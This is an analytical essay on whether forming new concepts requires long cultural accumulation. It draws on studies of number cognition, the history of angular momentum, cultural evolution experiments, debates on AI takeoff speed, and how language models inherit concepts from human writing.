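| How the spools were shown | Frank and colleagues | Everett |
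|---|---|---|
| In a line beside the balloons | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| In a line, in irregular groups | 50 of 56 | not tested |
| In a line at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, then hidden | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 | not tested |

In both studies, participants got fewer than half the trials right when they had to keep track of a number across time or space. The results differ on the easiest task. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand exact equality without number words, and that the words are a tool for remembering and comparing quantities. Everett points out that, unknown to Frank and colleagues, a linguist named Keren Madora had been teaching counting with newly coined number words in the village they visited. He thinks this probably explains the better result there but cannot be certain. Until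 someone settles the question, the safer conclusion is that people need number words to keep track of exact quantities, but may not need them to grasp that a quantity is exact.

The Pirahã also have little use for exact numbers, so their difficulties might come from their way of life rather than their language. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues separated these two explanations by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua. These "homesigners" could not hear Spanish, had never learned a sign language, and communicated with their own gestures. They had jobs, used money and could tell which of two banknotes was worth more.

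In the matching tasks, the homesigners were right 93% of the time for sets of up to three and 33% of the time for larger sets. On the larger sets, hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school scored 91%, and deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%. Another task showed that the homesigners knew a set has an exact size, though they had no reliable way of working it out. The experimenter put things in a box, showed the number on her fingers, and then added something, took something away or just stirred the contents. When the number had not changed, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When it had changed, they never repeated it, and they nearly always changed their answer in the right direction.

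Four people are a small sample, though the gap is large. A more serious problem is that homesigners lack a whole language, and Spaepen and colleagues leave open which part of language matters. Flaherty and Senghas (2011), in *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, came closer to isolating counting. They gave 11 tasks to 30 deaf adults of varying counting ability and 10 hearing adults. According to Columbia University's *Numbers and Numerosity*, adults without a number list they could recite failed to keep exact track of things shown one after another. Even a makeshift list was enough to do this. Adults who had learned number signs late in life could also do it, though they made more mistakes than people who had learned as children. To the researchers' surprise, some adults with no list could still find the exact size of a large set in certain situations.

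Similar evidence comes from people who can count, but not very far. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the Tsimane' of Bolivia in which people who could count only to about 20 seemed to switch to estimating beyond that point on the harder tasks. The paper's own study found that 12 speakers of Awetý, a language with exactly twenty number words, did about as well as Portuguese speakers on tasks that went up to 20. Because no task went higher, the study could not show whether the Awetý speakers would stay exact with larger numbers.

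Children can also use tools other than a list of words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites a study of Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for large exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne by using the spatial arrangement of the objects.

Premise 1 is therefore well supported for number. Most adults of normal intelligence do not invent a general way of counting for themselves, even when the people around them count. But an adult can learn one within part of a lifetime, so most of the time in premise 2 must have been spent making the first lists.

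### Two centuries of angular momentum

Angular momentum measures how much rotation a body has. For a small body circling a point, it is the mass times the speed times the distance from the point. It stays constant unless something twists the body, so a skater who pulls in her arms spins faster. Physicists now define it as

**L** = **r** × *m***v**

where **r** is the arrow from the chosen point to the body, *m* is the mass and **v** is the velocity. The sign × stands for the cross product, an operation that turns two arrows into a third at right angles to both. Sparavigna (2015), in *A Historical Discussion of Angular Momentum and its Euler Equation*, traces how physicists arrived at this idea, and the cross product comes late in the story.

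People had puzzled over spinning tops since antiquity. Plato said that a top is at rest and in motion at once. In the sixteenth century, Giovanni Battista Benedetti thought a body got lighter as it spun faster. Newton recognised that a top would go on turning if the air did not slow it, and compared it with the planets, which meet less resistance and keep moving far longer.

Newton also proved the law that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. This is the conservation of angular momentum in another form. Suppose a planet of mass *m* is at distance *r* from the Sun and moves at speed *v* perpendicular to the line between them. In a short time *t*, the line sweeps out a thin triangle of area ½*rvt*. The area swept per unit of time is therefore ½*rv*, and the angular momentum, *mrv*, is 2*m* times that. Newton had proved that angular momentum is constant without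 singling it out as a quantity in its own right.

In 1746 Daniel Bernoulli and Leonhard Euler both proved a conservation law for a small mass sliding in a smooth tube on a horizontal plane. Euler later worked out how rigid bodies rotate, including the rule that only outside forces can change their total angular momentum. János Segner had already shown that every body has three special axes about which it can spin steadily. None of this work used vectors, the mathematical arrows that appear in the modern definition. In 1803 Louis Poinsot proposed drawing a rotation as a line at right angles to the plane of rotation, and William Rankine's textbook of 1858 defined angular momentum in the modern sense. Rankine credited the name to R. B. Hayward; English writers had previously said "momentum of rotation". The cross product became standard only with the vector algebra of the late nineteenth century.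 In 1918 Emmy Noether showed that angular momentum is conserved because the laws of physics are the same in every direction.

It is hard to say when the concept of angular momentum was invented. If a concept is a unit that people can use to draw inferences, Euler had it. If it needs a direction as well as a size, Poinsot is a better candidate, and if it needs a general definition and a name, it dates from Rankine. The writer Tsvi Benson-Tilsen ran into this difficulty after suggesting that someone train a language model on text with angular momentum removed, because it was unclear whether the cross product would have to be removed too. He concluded that most concepts are large, many-sided and spread across intellectual history.

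The remark supports part of premise 2, since no one person made angular momentum. But it also makes "long" ambiguous, because the length depends on where we start and stop counting. The proofs of 1746 came 59 years after Newton's *Principia*, and Rankine came 171 years after it. Starting with Plato would add two thousand years, during most of which people had a toy and a puzzle but no theory of motion to connect them to. The same problem would arise for a machine, which might have most of the uses of a new concept well before anyone, including the machine, named it.

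### Work and waiting

Few people worked on angular momentum during those 171 years, and it was seldom their main concern. Euler also studied ship design, and Segner invented a waterwheel. Some of the time went into work that the concept needed. People had to solve problems about planets, tubes and solid bodies before they could know that the same quantity kept appearing. But the wait for a modern definition held physics back less than the dates suggest, because Euler could solve his problems without one.

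Nicaraguan Sign Language shows how quickly a community can build shared concepts once its members can talk to one another. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the Nicaraguan government opened a school and then a vocational programme that brought many deaf children together for the first time. Teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but the children began to gesture to each other, and a new language emerged, which each new group of children made more complex. Before 1990, its number signs varied from signer to signer, and people usually held up as many fingers as the number they meant. According to Columbia University, the signs quickly became standard in the early 1990s, in one-handed forms that were faster to make and no longer showed the number by the count of fingers.

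Signs for thinking and knowing developed too. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas, in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), compared adults who had learned the language in its early form with younger signers who had learned a fuller form. In one of the tests, described in Scientific American, a series of pictures shows a boy putting a toy under a bed and leaving, and another boy moving it. Participants choose the last picture, in which the first boy looks either where he left the toy or where it is now. According to The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, only participants who used signs such as "think" and "know" passed. The older signers had spent decades among people who held mistaken beliefs, but this had not been enough for them to pass. Pyers and Senghas followed the group for two years, and signers whose language developed in that time also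 got better at the test.

The study is good evidence that a shared language helps people reason about beliefs, though failing a picture test doesn't prove that someone has no idea that others can be wrong. It also supports the social half of premise 2, because the signers had a community, which homesigners lack. But the process took a few decades at most, not centuries. A critic can fairly reply that these concepts were new only to the signers. Spanish speakers around them already counted and talked about beliefs, so the signers may have had models to copy, even if they could learn little across the language barrier.

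Simultaneous discoveries involve concepts that were new to everyone. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently within about a decade of each other. Euclid's assumption about parallel lines had troubled mathematicians for some two thousand years before Nikolai Lobachevsky, in 1829, and János Bolyai, in 1832, each published a geometry without it. When two people independently take the same step at nearly the same time, it probably depended on certain ideas being available and someone working on the problem, rather than on a unique genius or another century of debate.

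The proofs of 1746 are weaker evidence of this kind, because Bernoulli and Euler were old colleagues working on the same problem. Simultaneous discovery in general is evidence about the last step, not about the earlier steps that made it possible. Leibniz needed the algebra of curves, which was only a few decades old. A faster thinker in 1500 would have had to invent that algebra first, and we can't tell from the history how long that would have taken.

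Sometimes a community lacks a concept because it does not want it. The Pirahã have had contact with Brazilians for more than two centuries without adopting their number words, which Everett attributes to a general reluctance to take on outsiders' tools that they see no use for. Speakers of the Pano languages, elsewhere in Amazonia, also had few number words. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* describes how, under growing economic pressure, they have coined new expressions for quantities and borrowed many Spanish numerals. The Pirahã had little need to count, so their two centuries without adopting number words are almost no evidence of how hard counting is to learn.

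## Brains or culture: what made humans capable

Counting is one of the tools that people inherit, and Premise 1 claims that human conceptual ability consists largely of such tools. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) applies this idea to human ability as a whole, arguing that people are clever because communities share information over generations, not because individual brains are powerful. If so, improving the design of a single mind would do little to make it more capable, as Chollet argued.

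### The case for culture

Henrich and Muthukrishna call a network of minds that learn from one another a "collective brain". It helps its members mainly by giving them ideas that are hard to think of but easy to learn. People seem to have invented the wheel only once, in Eurasia. Once they had working wheels to look at, people could apply the idea in other ways, first to carts and pottery and much later to mills and clocks. Similarly, fractions and algebra let schoolchildren solve problems that the cleverest people in earlier societies could not have solved.

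People also inherit standards for judging ideas. For more than 2,000 years, Chinese emperors relied on dream interpreters when making state decisions. Most people who now reject dreams as evidence have never looked into the question; they grew up among others who rejected them.

Culture seems to affect how well people reason, too. Over the last century, IQ test scores rose greatly in the richest countries, even on pattern puzzles meant to be free of cultural influence. In rural American towns, scores rose as schools, roads and railways connected them to the rest of the country. Genes can't have changed that quickly. Better food and health may explain part of the rise, but there is good evidence that schooling itself raises scores.

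The same account could explain why human brains grew. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of the process with 50 groups that each started with ten individuals. Each individual has a brain of size *b* and an amount of useful knowledge *a*, which cannot exceed *b*. A larger brain makes survival less likely, while more knowledge makes it more likely. Individuals can find things out for themselves or copy others.

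Under most conditions, the simulated individuals went on learning mainly by themselves, but a feedback loop began under a narrow range of conditions. Copying let knowledge build up over generations, this knowledge made the benefits of larger brains outweigh their drawbacks, and larger brains could hold more knowledge. The loop was more likely if individuals copied accurately and were also good at learning on their own, because someone has to learn something before others can copy it.

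A simulation can show only that such a loop is possible. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) reports some evidence for it in living apes. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have had more chances to learn from each other. In zoos, where both species live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The two species may differ for other reasons, but the result fits the idea that social learning favours brains that are also better at working things out alone.

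The cultural account therefore gives brains a larger role than its slogan suggests. Henrich and Muthukrishna write that the human line gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and they think these neurons served learning from others. Brains probably stopped growing at least 200,000 years ago, perhaps because larger heads made birth too dangerous, but knowledge continued to accumulate.

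### Apes and two-year-olds

If humans simply had better general-purpose brains than apes, even small children should do better than apes at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children in Germany aged two and a half. In the physical tasks, they had to track hidden rewards, compare quantities and use tools. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying to do. The shares of correct responses included:

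| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but far better at learning from people. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no general-intelligence factor, meaning no single ability that explained success on all the tasks. They conclude that the difference between humans and apes is not simply more "cerebral horsepower".

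None of the tasks required an abstract concept. The tie on quantities fits Carey's account of number, since children of that age have barely begun to learn what number words mean. The children already had a much better means of acquiring concepts from other people.

The toddlers tied with the chimpanzees on physical tasks, but the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the toddlers' brains were still developing. The tie therefore doesn't show how an untaught human adult would compare with an adult chimpanzee. The children also did better than both ape species on three of the four causal tasks, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's intentions as one example. If so, humans would have an inborn advantage in forming concepts such as force, as well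 as in learning them.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Researchers tested whether people can improve a device over generations without understanding it, in an experiment with 140 students in Lille. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long, with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Its speed depended on how far the weights were from the axle and on where its centre of mass was at the start. The students worked in chains, and each had five tries at making the wheel faster. The next student in the chain saw the last two settings and how well they had worked.

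In 14 chains of five students, the wheels' average speed on each student's last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, with a possible maximum of about 154. As a test of understanding, the students also predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so understanding did not improve as the wheels got faster.

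In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Students who received a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, probably because they stopped trying wheels that would have revealed the other factor's effect.

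Physicists describe the effect of the weights' distance from the axle with the concept of moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change a body's spin. The students did not need this concept to build a fast wheel. The experiment therefore shows skills accumulating but gives little sign that concepts did too. People could likewise have improved boats or bows for a long time while forming few new concepts.

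This result supports the cultural-accumulation argument's claim that people achieve things together that they could not have reasoned out. But it also casts doubt on premise 4, because a machine might improve chips or training methods as the students improved the wheel, by keeping whatever worked. The test was small, with 25 tries per chain and only two factors that mattered. The students' tries also weren't random, so their intuitions about moving objects accounted for some of the improvement.

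### Keeping a rare algorithm alive

An algorithm is closer to a concept than a good setting of weights is, because its user has to grasp a rule that works in many cases. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) studied how such rules spread among 3,450 people online, organised into 20 populations of 12 generations each. Each participant had to sort six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. Participants earned more by using fewer comparisons.

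Two methods became common. In selection sort, you compare the first position with each of the other five, then the second with each of the remaining four, and so on. This always works and takes

5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15

comparisons. In gnome sort, the next comparison depends on the result of the last. You move an image back along the row until a pair fails to swap, then return to where you left off. This sometimes takes only five comparisons, but it is harder to explain and to learn.

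The first generation worked alone. In half the populations, later participants could see how well members of the previous generation had done and choose whom to learn from. Gnome sort came to dominate eight of these ten populations. In the other half, participants could not see the scores, and selection sort dominated nine of the ten by the last few generations. Unable to pick out good teachers, these populations settled on the method that was easier to pass on.

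The experiment supports the part of premise 2 about social selection, but people could discover gnome sort without learning it from others. Twenty of the 150 people in the first generation, all working alone, found it. The later generations mattered because most people did not find it and many who saw it failed to learn it. Even among participants who learned from a high performer, 65% did not become high performers. A machine that could copy an algorithm exactly would avoid this problem.

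Thompson and colleagues also had some people practise alone for 52 trials, as many as four generations would have had. These people did better than the populations that could not choose their teachers, but worse than those that could. Extra practice time for one person therefore replaced only some of the benefit of a community.

Like most research in the field, the experiment is mainly about how ideas survive. *Not by transmission alone* points out that most work on the dynamics of cultural evolution has concentrated on transmission and selection, and calls for more attention to invention. This is a gap in the evidence for premise 2, which concerns how concepts arise as well as how they spread. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* does address invention, and argues that large leaps rarely come from reasoning about causes and usually come from luck and recombining existing ideas.

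### What brains add

If luck and recombination were enough, a community of very simple minds should do well. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested this with a computer game in which players combined basic materials into tools, and used the tools to make and decorate a totem pole. Some players worked alone, and others worked in groups of six who could see each other's discoveries and how to make them. The researchers also ran programs that tried combinations at random, either alone or with access to a group's discoveries. The average scores were:

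| Player | Alone | In a group of six |
|---|---|---|
| People | 181 | 1,461 |
| Random programs | 51 | 99 |

Being in a group multiplied people's scores by eight, which strongly supports Henrich and Muthukrishna. But a person working alone still did better than the average program in a group. People also gained far more from a group than the programs did. People in groups scored four times the roughly 350 expected if the benefits of a human mind and of a group simply multiplied.

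The exact ratios depend on how the game awards points, and any ape thinks much better than a random program. The human players also brought culture with them, since they already knew what an axe was for. Still, people's choices were far from random. On their first try, the 60 people who played alone used only 20 of the 209 possible combinations. They had a sense of which ideas were worth trying, and that sense became more valuable when they had other people's discoveries to work with.

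Apes show the importance of brains more directly. The apes in the 2007 study grew up in close contact with people, yet they learned little by watching. No chimpanzee raised among humans has learned algebra. A defender of the cultural account can reply that such a chimpanzee lacks the ability to learn from others, not general intelligence. But that ability also depends on the brain. If a change in the brain gave our ancestors access to culture, a different change might let a machine use culture far better than we do.

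Premise 1 can therefore be true without supporting the conclusion that critics draw from it. If a farmer puts different amounts of fertiliser on fields that get the same rain, fertiliser will explain the differences in the harvest, but more rain might still change the harvest. Similarly, brains have barely changed, so they can't explain why people know more than their ancestors did, but better brains might still make a difference.

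What limits progress also depends on the circumstances. A chimpanzee in a classroom has access to the concepts but cannot learn them. If Newton had lived in 1500, he would have been just as able but would have lacked the algebra he needed. An AI trained on human writing starts with at least a large part of the concepts people have developed, so the quality of its thinking could limit its progress, even if culture limited people's progress for most of their history.

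### Human evolution as a precedent for takeoff

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from this history. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers how much a mind gains by using each improvement in its thinking to make further improvements. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each splitting atom causes more than one other to split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one.

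Yudkowsky's evidence that the gains could be large comes partly from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison greatly oversimplified, but says a more careful analysis leads to roughly the same conclusion, that substantial gains in ability did not need ever larger amounts of evolution. On this reading, a fairly small change in brains had huge effects, and a small change in an AI's design might too. He adds that people have never been able to use inventions such as agriculture and science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve itself, so he expects its abilities to grow much faster than ours did.

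Some participants in the discussion of a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano replied using Henrich's work, attributing the huge effects to culture, which began to accumulate once our ancestors overcame a difficulty that stops most species. A large brain's benefits don't outweigh its drawbacks unless there is enough know-how to learn, but that know-how can't build up without fairly large brains. Henrich speculates that living on the ground helped our ancestors overcome this difficulty by freeing their hands for tools and bringing them together in larger groups.

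One participant described the start of cultural accumulation as a one-time step from zero to one. An AI that accumulated culture slightly faster than people do would be a useful addition to the human economy, but would not advance far beyond human civilisation.

This reply weakens Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution, because brains and culture changed together and we can't easily separate their effects. But its conclusion depends on the word "slightly". A community of AIs that accumulated knowledge a hundred times faster than people would not need another step from zero to one. The reply also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment. Human culture has always depended on brains that nobody could redesign, so its history can't show what happens when learners redesign themselves.

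The AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further and argues that human evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead during training, as human abilities did during evolution. In his account, most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information forward, but culture gave humans a way to pass on what they learned.

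Pope illustrates the difference with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Suppose that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture. Culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes:

1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

This comparison treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of evolution. Pope thinks the brain's adjustments are probably worth more, but nobody has measured the value of either. He mainly argues that the leap in human capability came from starting to retain what brains had been learning all along.

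According to Pope, AI training already exploits this advantage. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived learners and discarding what they learned. They train each new model from scratch, but reusing the computation from earlier models would add little. If each run uses ten times as much computation as the last, for example, the earlier runs together used only about 11% as much as the latest one.

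Jan Kulveit disputes the biology in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, noting that animals already pass on information outside their genes, through teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. If keeping what brains learn was so valuable, it is odd that evolution had left so much of the benefit unused. Kulveit suggests the important event may instead have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search process that ran faster than genetic evolution and led to discoveries like fire and trade. A small discovery might have been enough to start it.

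Pope's account can be consistent with the fact that animals also learn from their parents. A young ape that learns what its mother knew gets a head start, but knowledge doesn't accumulate if each generation passes on the same amount. Humans can pass on more each time. Even so, Kulveit is right that we don't know what made this possible, and Pope's case for ignoring evolution depends on knowing it. A single change in how people passed on knowledge also does not obviously explain why progress sped up again with agriculture, which began about 12,000 years ago, long after modern humans appeared.

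Kulveit also thought AI systems still had a large inefficiency of this kind. His example was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which kept nothing a user had explained to it once the user opened a new conversation. In that respect it resembled Pope's animals, whose learning dies with them. AI systems that leave proofs, tools and notes for later systems, as Genewein and colleagues describe, would waste less of what they learn.

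Pope says a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems came to do most of the research that improves AI, or gathered new training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap.

His explanation of the human leap also weakens the cultural-accumulation argument. If losing most of what they learned was the main thing that held our ancestors back, then some of the time humans took to form concepts was due to that loss rather than to the difficulty of the concepts. A machine that kept and copied what it learned would not need that extra time.

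## What an AI inherits from human writing

A language model, an AI system that learns by predicting text, doesn't have to rediscover number or momentum, because people have already written about them. This is the most direct reply to the cultural-accumulation argument. Physicists took 171 years to get from Newton's *Principia* to Rankine's definition of angular momentum, but a model can learn from both, along with Brahmagupta's rules for debts and many physics exercises, in a single training run that takes months. Even if concepts arise only through long social processes, as premise 2 claims, the model can use the results, as a pupil does.

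If the model has learned human concepts and not just the words for them, it has learned them quickly. A critic can accept this and still argue that writing leaves out something people need to form new concepts.

### How predicting text can teach a concept

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it gives a probability to each possible next word in a text. The training program then changes the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable, without anyone specifying what the words mean.

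Suppose the text includes physics exercises. A 2 kg trolley moving at 3 metres a second hits a stationary 1 kg trolley and sticks to it. How fast do they move off? Momentum stays the same, so

2 × 3 = (2 + 1) × *v*, which gives *v* = 2

A model could memorise the answers to the momentum exercises it has seen, but the exercises can vary endlessly, with different numbers, or with lorries or ice skaters instead of trolleys. A model that multiplies mass by velocity and keeps the total constant can predict all the answers, including ones it has never seen, and has less to store. Training therefore favours something that functions like the concept of momentum, though a cruder rule may remain if it gets most of the answers right.

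Interpretability researchers look inside models to find out which of these has happened. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that suited the new position. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a pattern of activity that appeared at mistakes in code in several programming languages. When they strengthened the pattern while the model read a correct program, it predicted an error message. In both experiments, changing the pattern changed the output, so the models were using the patterns, not just producing them as a by-product.

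The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are more cautious about such findings in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They note that researchers may link a pattern to something they can name without understanding exactly what the pattern does, and that some of a model's internal abstractions may match no human concept. Such an abstraction might count as a new concept, but people can't build on it until someone works out what it is.

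### Imitation and innovation

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. Just as a market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know about a product, a language model sums up an enormous body of text, which it can also reorganise. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

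The psychologist Alison Gopnik, one of the four authors, contrasts imitation, which passes on what others know, with innovation, which discovers something new. Culture needs both, and "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". People act on the world, build models of it and revise them as evidence comes in. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not do the same, but in 2025 they thought that existing systems were very far from doing so and that making large models bigger would not help.

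Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested the contrast by asking children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but you can trace around the bottom of a teapot. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the models, which date from 2023 or earlier, did so less often. The test requires little innovation, since using a teapot as a stencil gives a familiar object a new use but needs no new concept.

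James Evans, a sociologist and another of the four authors, has since drawn a far more optimistic conclusion from the same starting point. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call language models the "cultural ratchet made computationally active", using the psychologist Michael Tomasello's image for cumulative culture. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together, such as language and writing, and that the next will come from societies of people and AI agents. An agent with a difficult problem could start copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

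Both sides therefore agree that models owe their abilities to human culture. If a model's abilities come entirely from this inheritance, they cannot go beyond what people have written. But a model that can also add to what it inherits starts from a point that took people thousands of years to reach.

Farrell and Shalizi give a statistical reason to expect a limit. A model trained to do well on average does worse in rare situations, so it will be least reliable in novel ones. This is a fair point, but which situations are novel depends on what the model has learned. A physics exercise about trolleys with new numbers is unfamiliar to a model that memorised answers but routine for one that has learned to use momentum. Farrell and colleagues also suggest that models could find patterns across human knowledge that no single person can see, which would be more than imitation.

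According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks that the model learns by trial and error, have begun to take as much computing power as the initial training on human writing, or more. A model trained this way learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from what people wrote.

### What writing leaves out

The word "inherit" can cover three things:

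- **Concepts that people have written down**, such as the definition of angular momentum.
- **Skill in using them**, such as seeing that a question about a spinning skater calls for angular momentum when the question doesn't mention it.
- **The practices that produce new concepts**, such as noticing an odd result, trying out definitions, criticising them and dropping the ones that lead nowhere.

Textbooks state definitions, and their worked examples teach a good deal of the skill. The practices are harder to learn from text, because a published paper usually presents the idea that worked and includes little about the ones its authors abandoned. Someone who reads only Rankine's textbook learns what angular momentum is, but not how a century of problems about planets, tubes and spinning bodies made it worth defining.

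The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists depend on it too. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None got one to work from written accounts alone. The successful groups had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

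Collins later distinguished several reasons why knowledge stays tacit. Sometimes people could write it down but haven't, perhaps because they don't realise that a detail matters. An AI could discover such details by experiment. Other knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance, which is more of a problem for a robot than for a machine that forms concepts. The critic's strongest example is knowledge that people get only by taking part in a community. This is how physicists learn which questions other physicists find worth asking, and so which half-formed ideas deserve another year of work.

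AI researchers call a similar ability "research taste". *TastyBench*, a project to measure it in language models, defines it as the intuition and judgement behind a researcher's decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It divides research taste into strategic taste, which includes choosing a problem and noticing which anomalies are interesting, and tactical taste, which includes designing experiments and interpreting results.

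But newcomers do acquire tacit knowledge. Shalizi (2025) observes that culture always takes some external form when it passes between minds, even if that form is a demonstration or an example of someone at work. An apprentice learns by watching, trying and being corrected. AI agents can now do some of this, since they run code, use tools, see what goes wrong and take part in research projects. They can do more of it in AI research, where most experiments run on computers, than in a laser laboratory.

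Practice can also give a model some of the habits of a community. Evans and colleagues report that when developers reward a model only for reasoning accurately, its written reasoning becomes more like a conversation, with questions, objections and checks. Prompting the models to reason this way showed that the conversations partly caused their better answers. The models had already been trained on many human arguments, so the reward may have strengthened a habit they had learned from text. Even so, they criticized their own reasoning more than they had after text prediction alone.

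### Are existing concepts enough?

A machine might be able to improve itself without forming new concepts, in which case premise 4 would be false. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who proposed the experiment of removing angular momentum from a model's training text, discussed this with readers of his post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023). He wrote there that language models have "fixed, partial concepts". In his view, models can combine these concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, but the concepts do not grow or change to fit new circumstances, and sooner or later a model fails to use a new analogy that a person would grasp.

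Benson-Tilsen also warned against judging models as we judge people. If someone talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise its structures in an unfamiliar setting, or could work out the effect of removing one property. He thinks this inference fails for models, because developers have trained them on tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by the data. Much of what would reveal real understanding takes a long time and is hard to score.

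A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Views on when AGI comes* no longer thought that slowness in learning new concepts was a big obstacle to superhuman AI. They reasoned that people rarely invent powerful new concepts, and that those concepts spread slowly. Skilled use of the concepts already in books should therefore be enough for recursive self-improvement, and for intelligence far beyond the human level. If AI systems later needed new concepts, they could test candidates in simulations, check the results against reality and retrain themselves on what survived.

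Benson-Tilsen replied that he did not think the models used existing concepts skillfully. He added that he meant a model forming new concepts would be a sign of dangerous abilities, not that the models' failure to form them was an obstacle.

Later in the discussion, Benson-Tilsen mentioned people who think the "convex hull" of existing concepts is enough to start fast self-improvement. The convex hull of some pins in a board is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, and here it stands for everything we can reach by blending the concepts we have. He doubts such claims because research has several parts, and AI may speed up only some of them. Suppose one part takes 50 days and two others take 25 days each. If AI cuts the first part to half a day, the project takes 50.5 days instead of 100. Making that part ten times faster again would save less than half a day more. For progress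 to keep accelerating, AI would have to help more and more with every part, including coming up with really new ideas.

The history of AI gives some idea of how often research needs new concepts. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last decade, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Over ten years, that would multiply efficiency by about 59,000. They attribute the gains largely to many small changes, with a smaller contribution from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. This supports the commenter's view, since small changes probably seldom need a new concept. However, breakthroughs also create new things to refine, so the small changes might run out without more breakthroughs.

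Nick Tarleton, another participant, thought fixed, partial concepts probably did keep language models from becoming general AI. But he asked why a model that learned less from each example than a person does could not make up the difference with more computing power. Benson-Tilsen answered that the extra computing concerned him less than what the need for so many examples suggested. He took it as a sign that AI developers had not yet found the methods that let people learn quickly and form new ideas. On that view, more computing power would help a model do more of what it can already do, but would not give it the missing ability.

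### Skill with existing concepts in 2026

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have since tested the kind of skill that Benson-Tilsen denied that models have. *TasteVal* measures how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. It uses eight new, unpublished tasks on problems such as selecting training data. The model under test only proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single processor. At least two of 24 human experts tried each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

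Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, so it would need about 17 hours to match what they achieved in 40. The size of this lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months.

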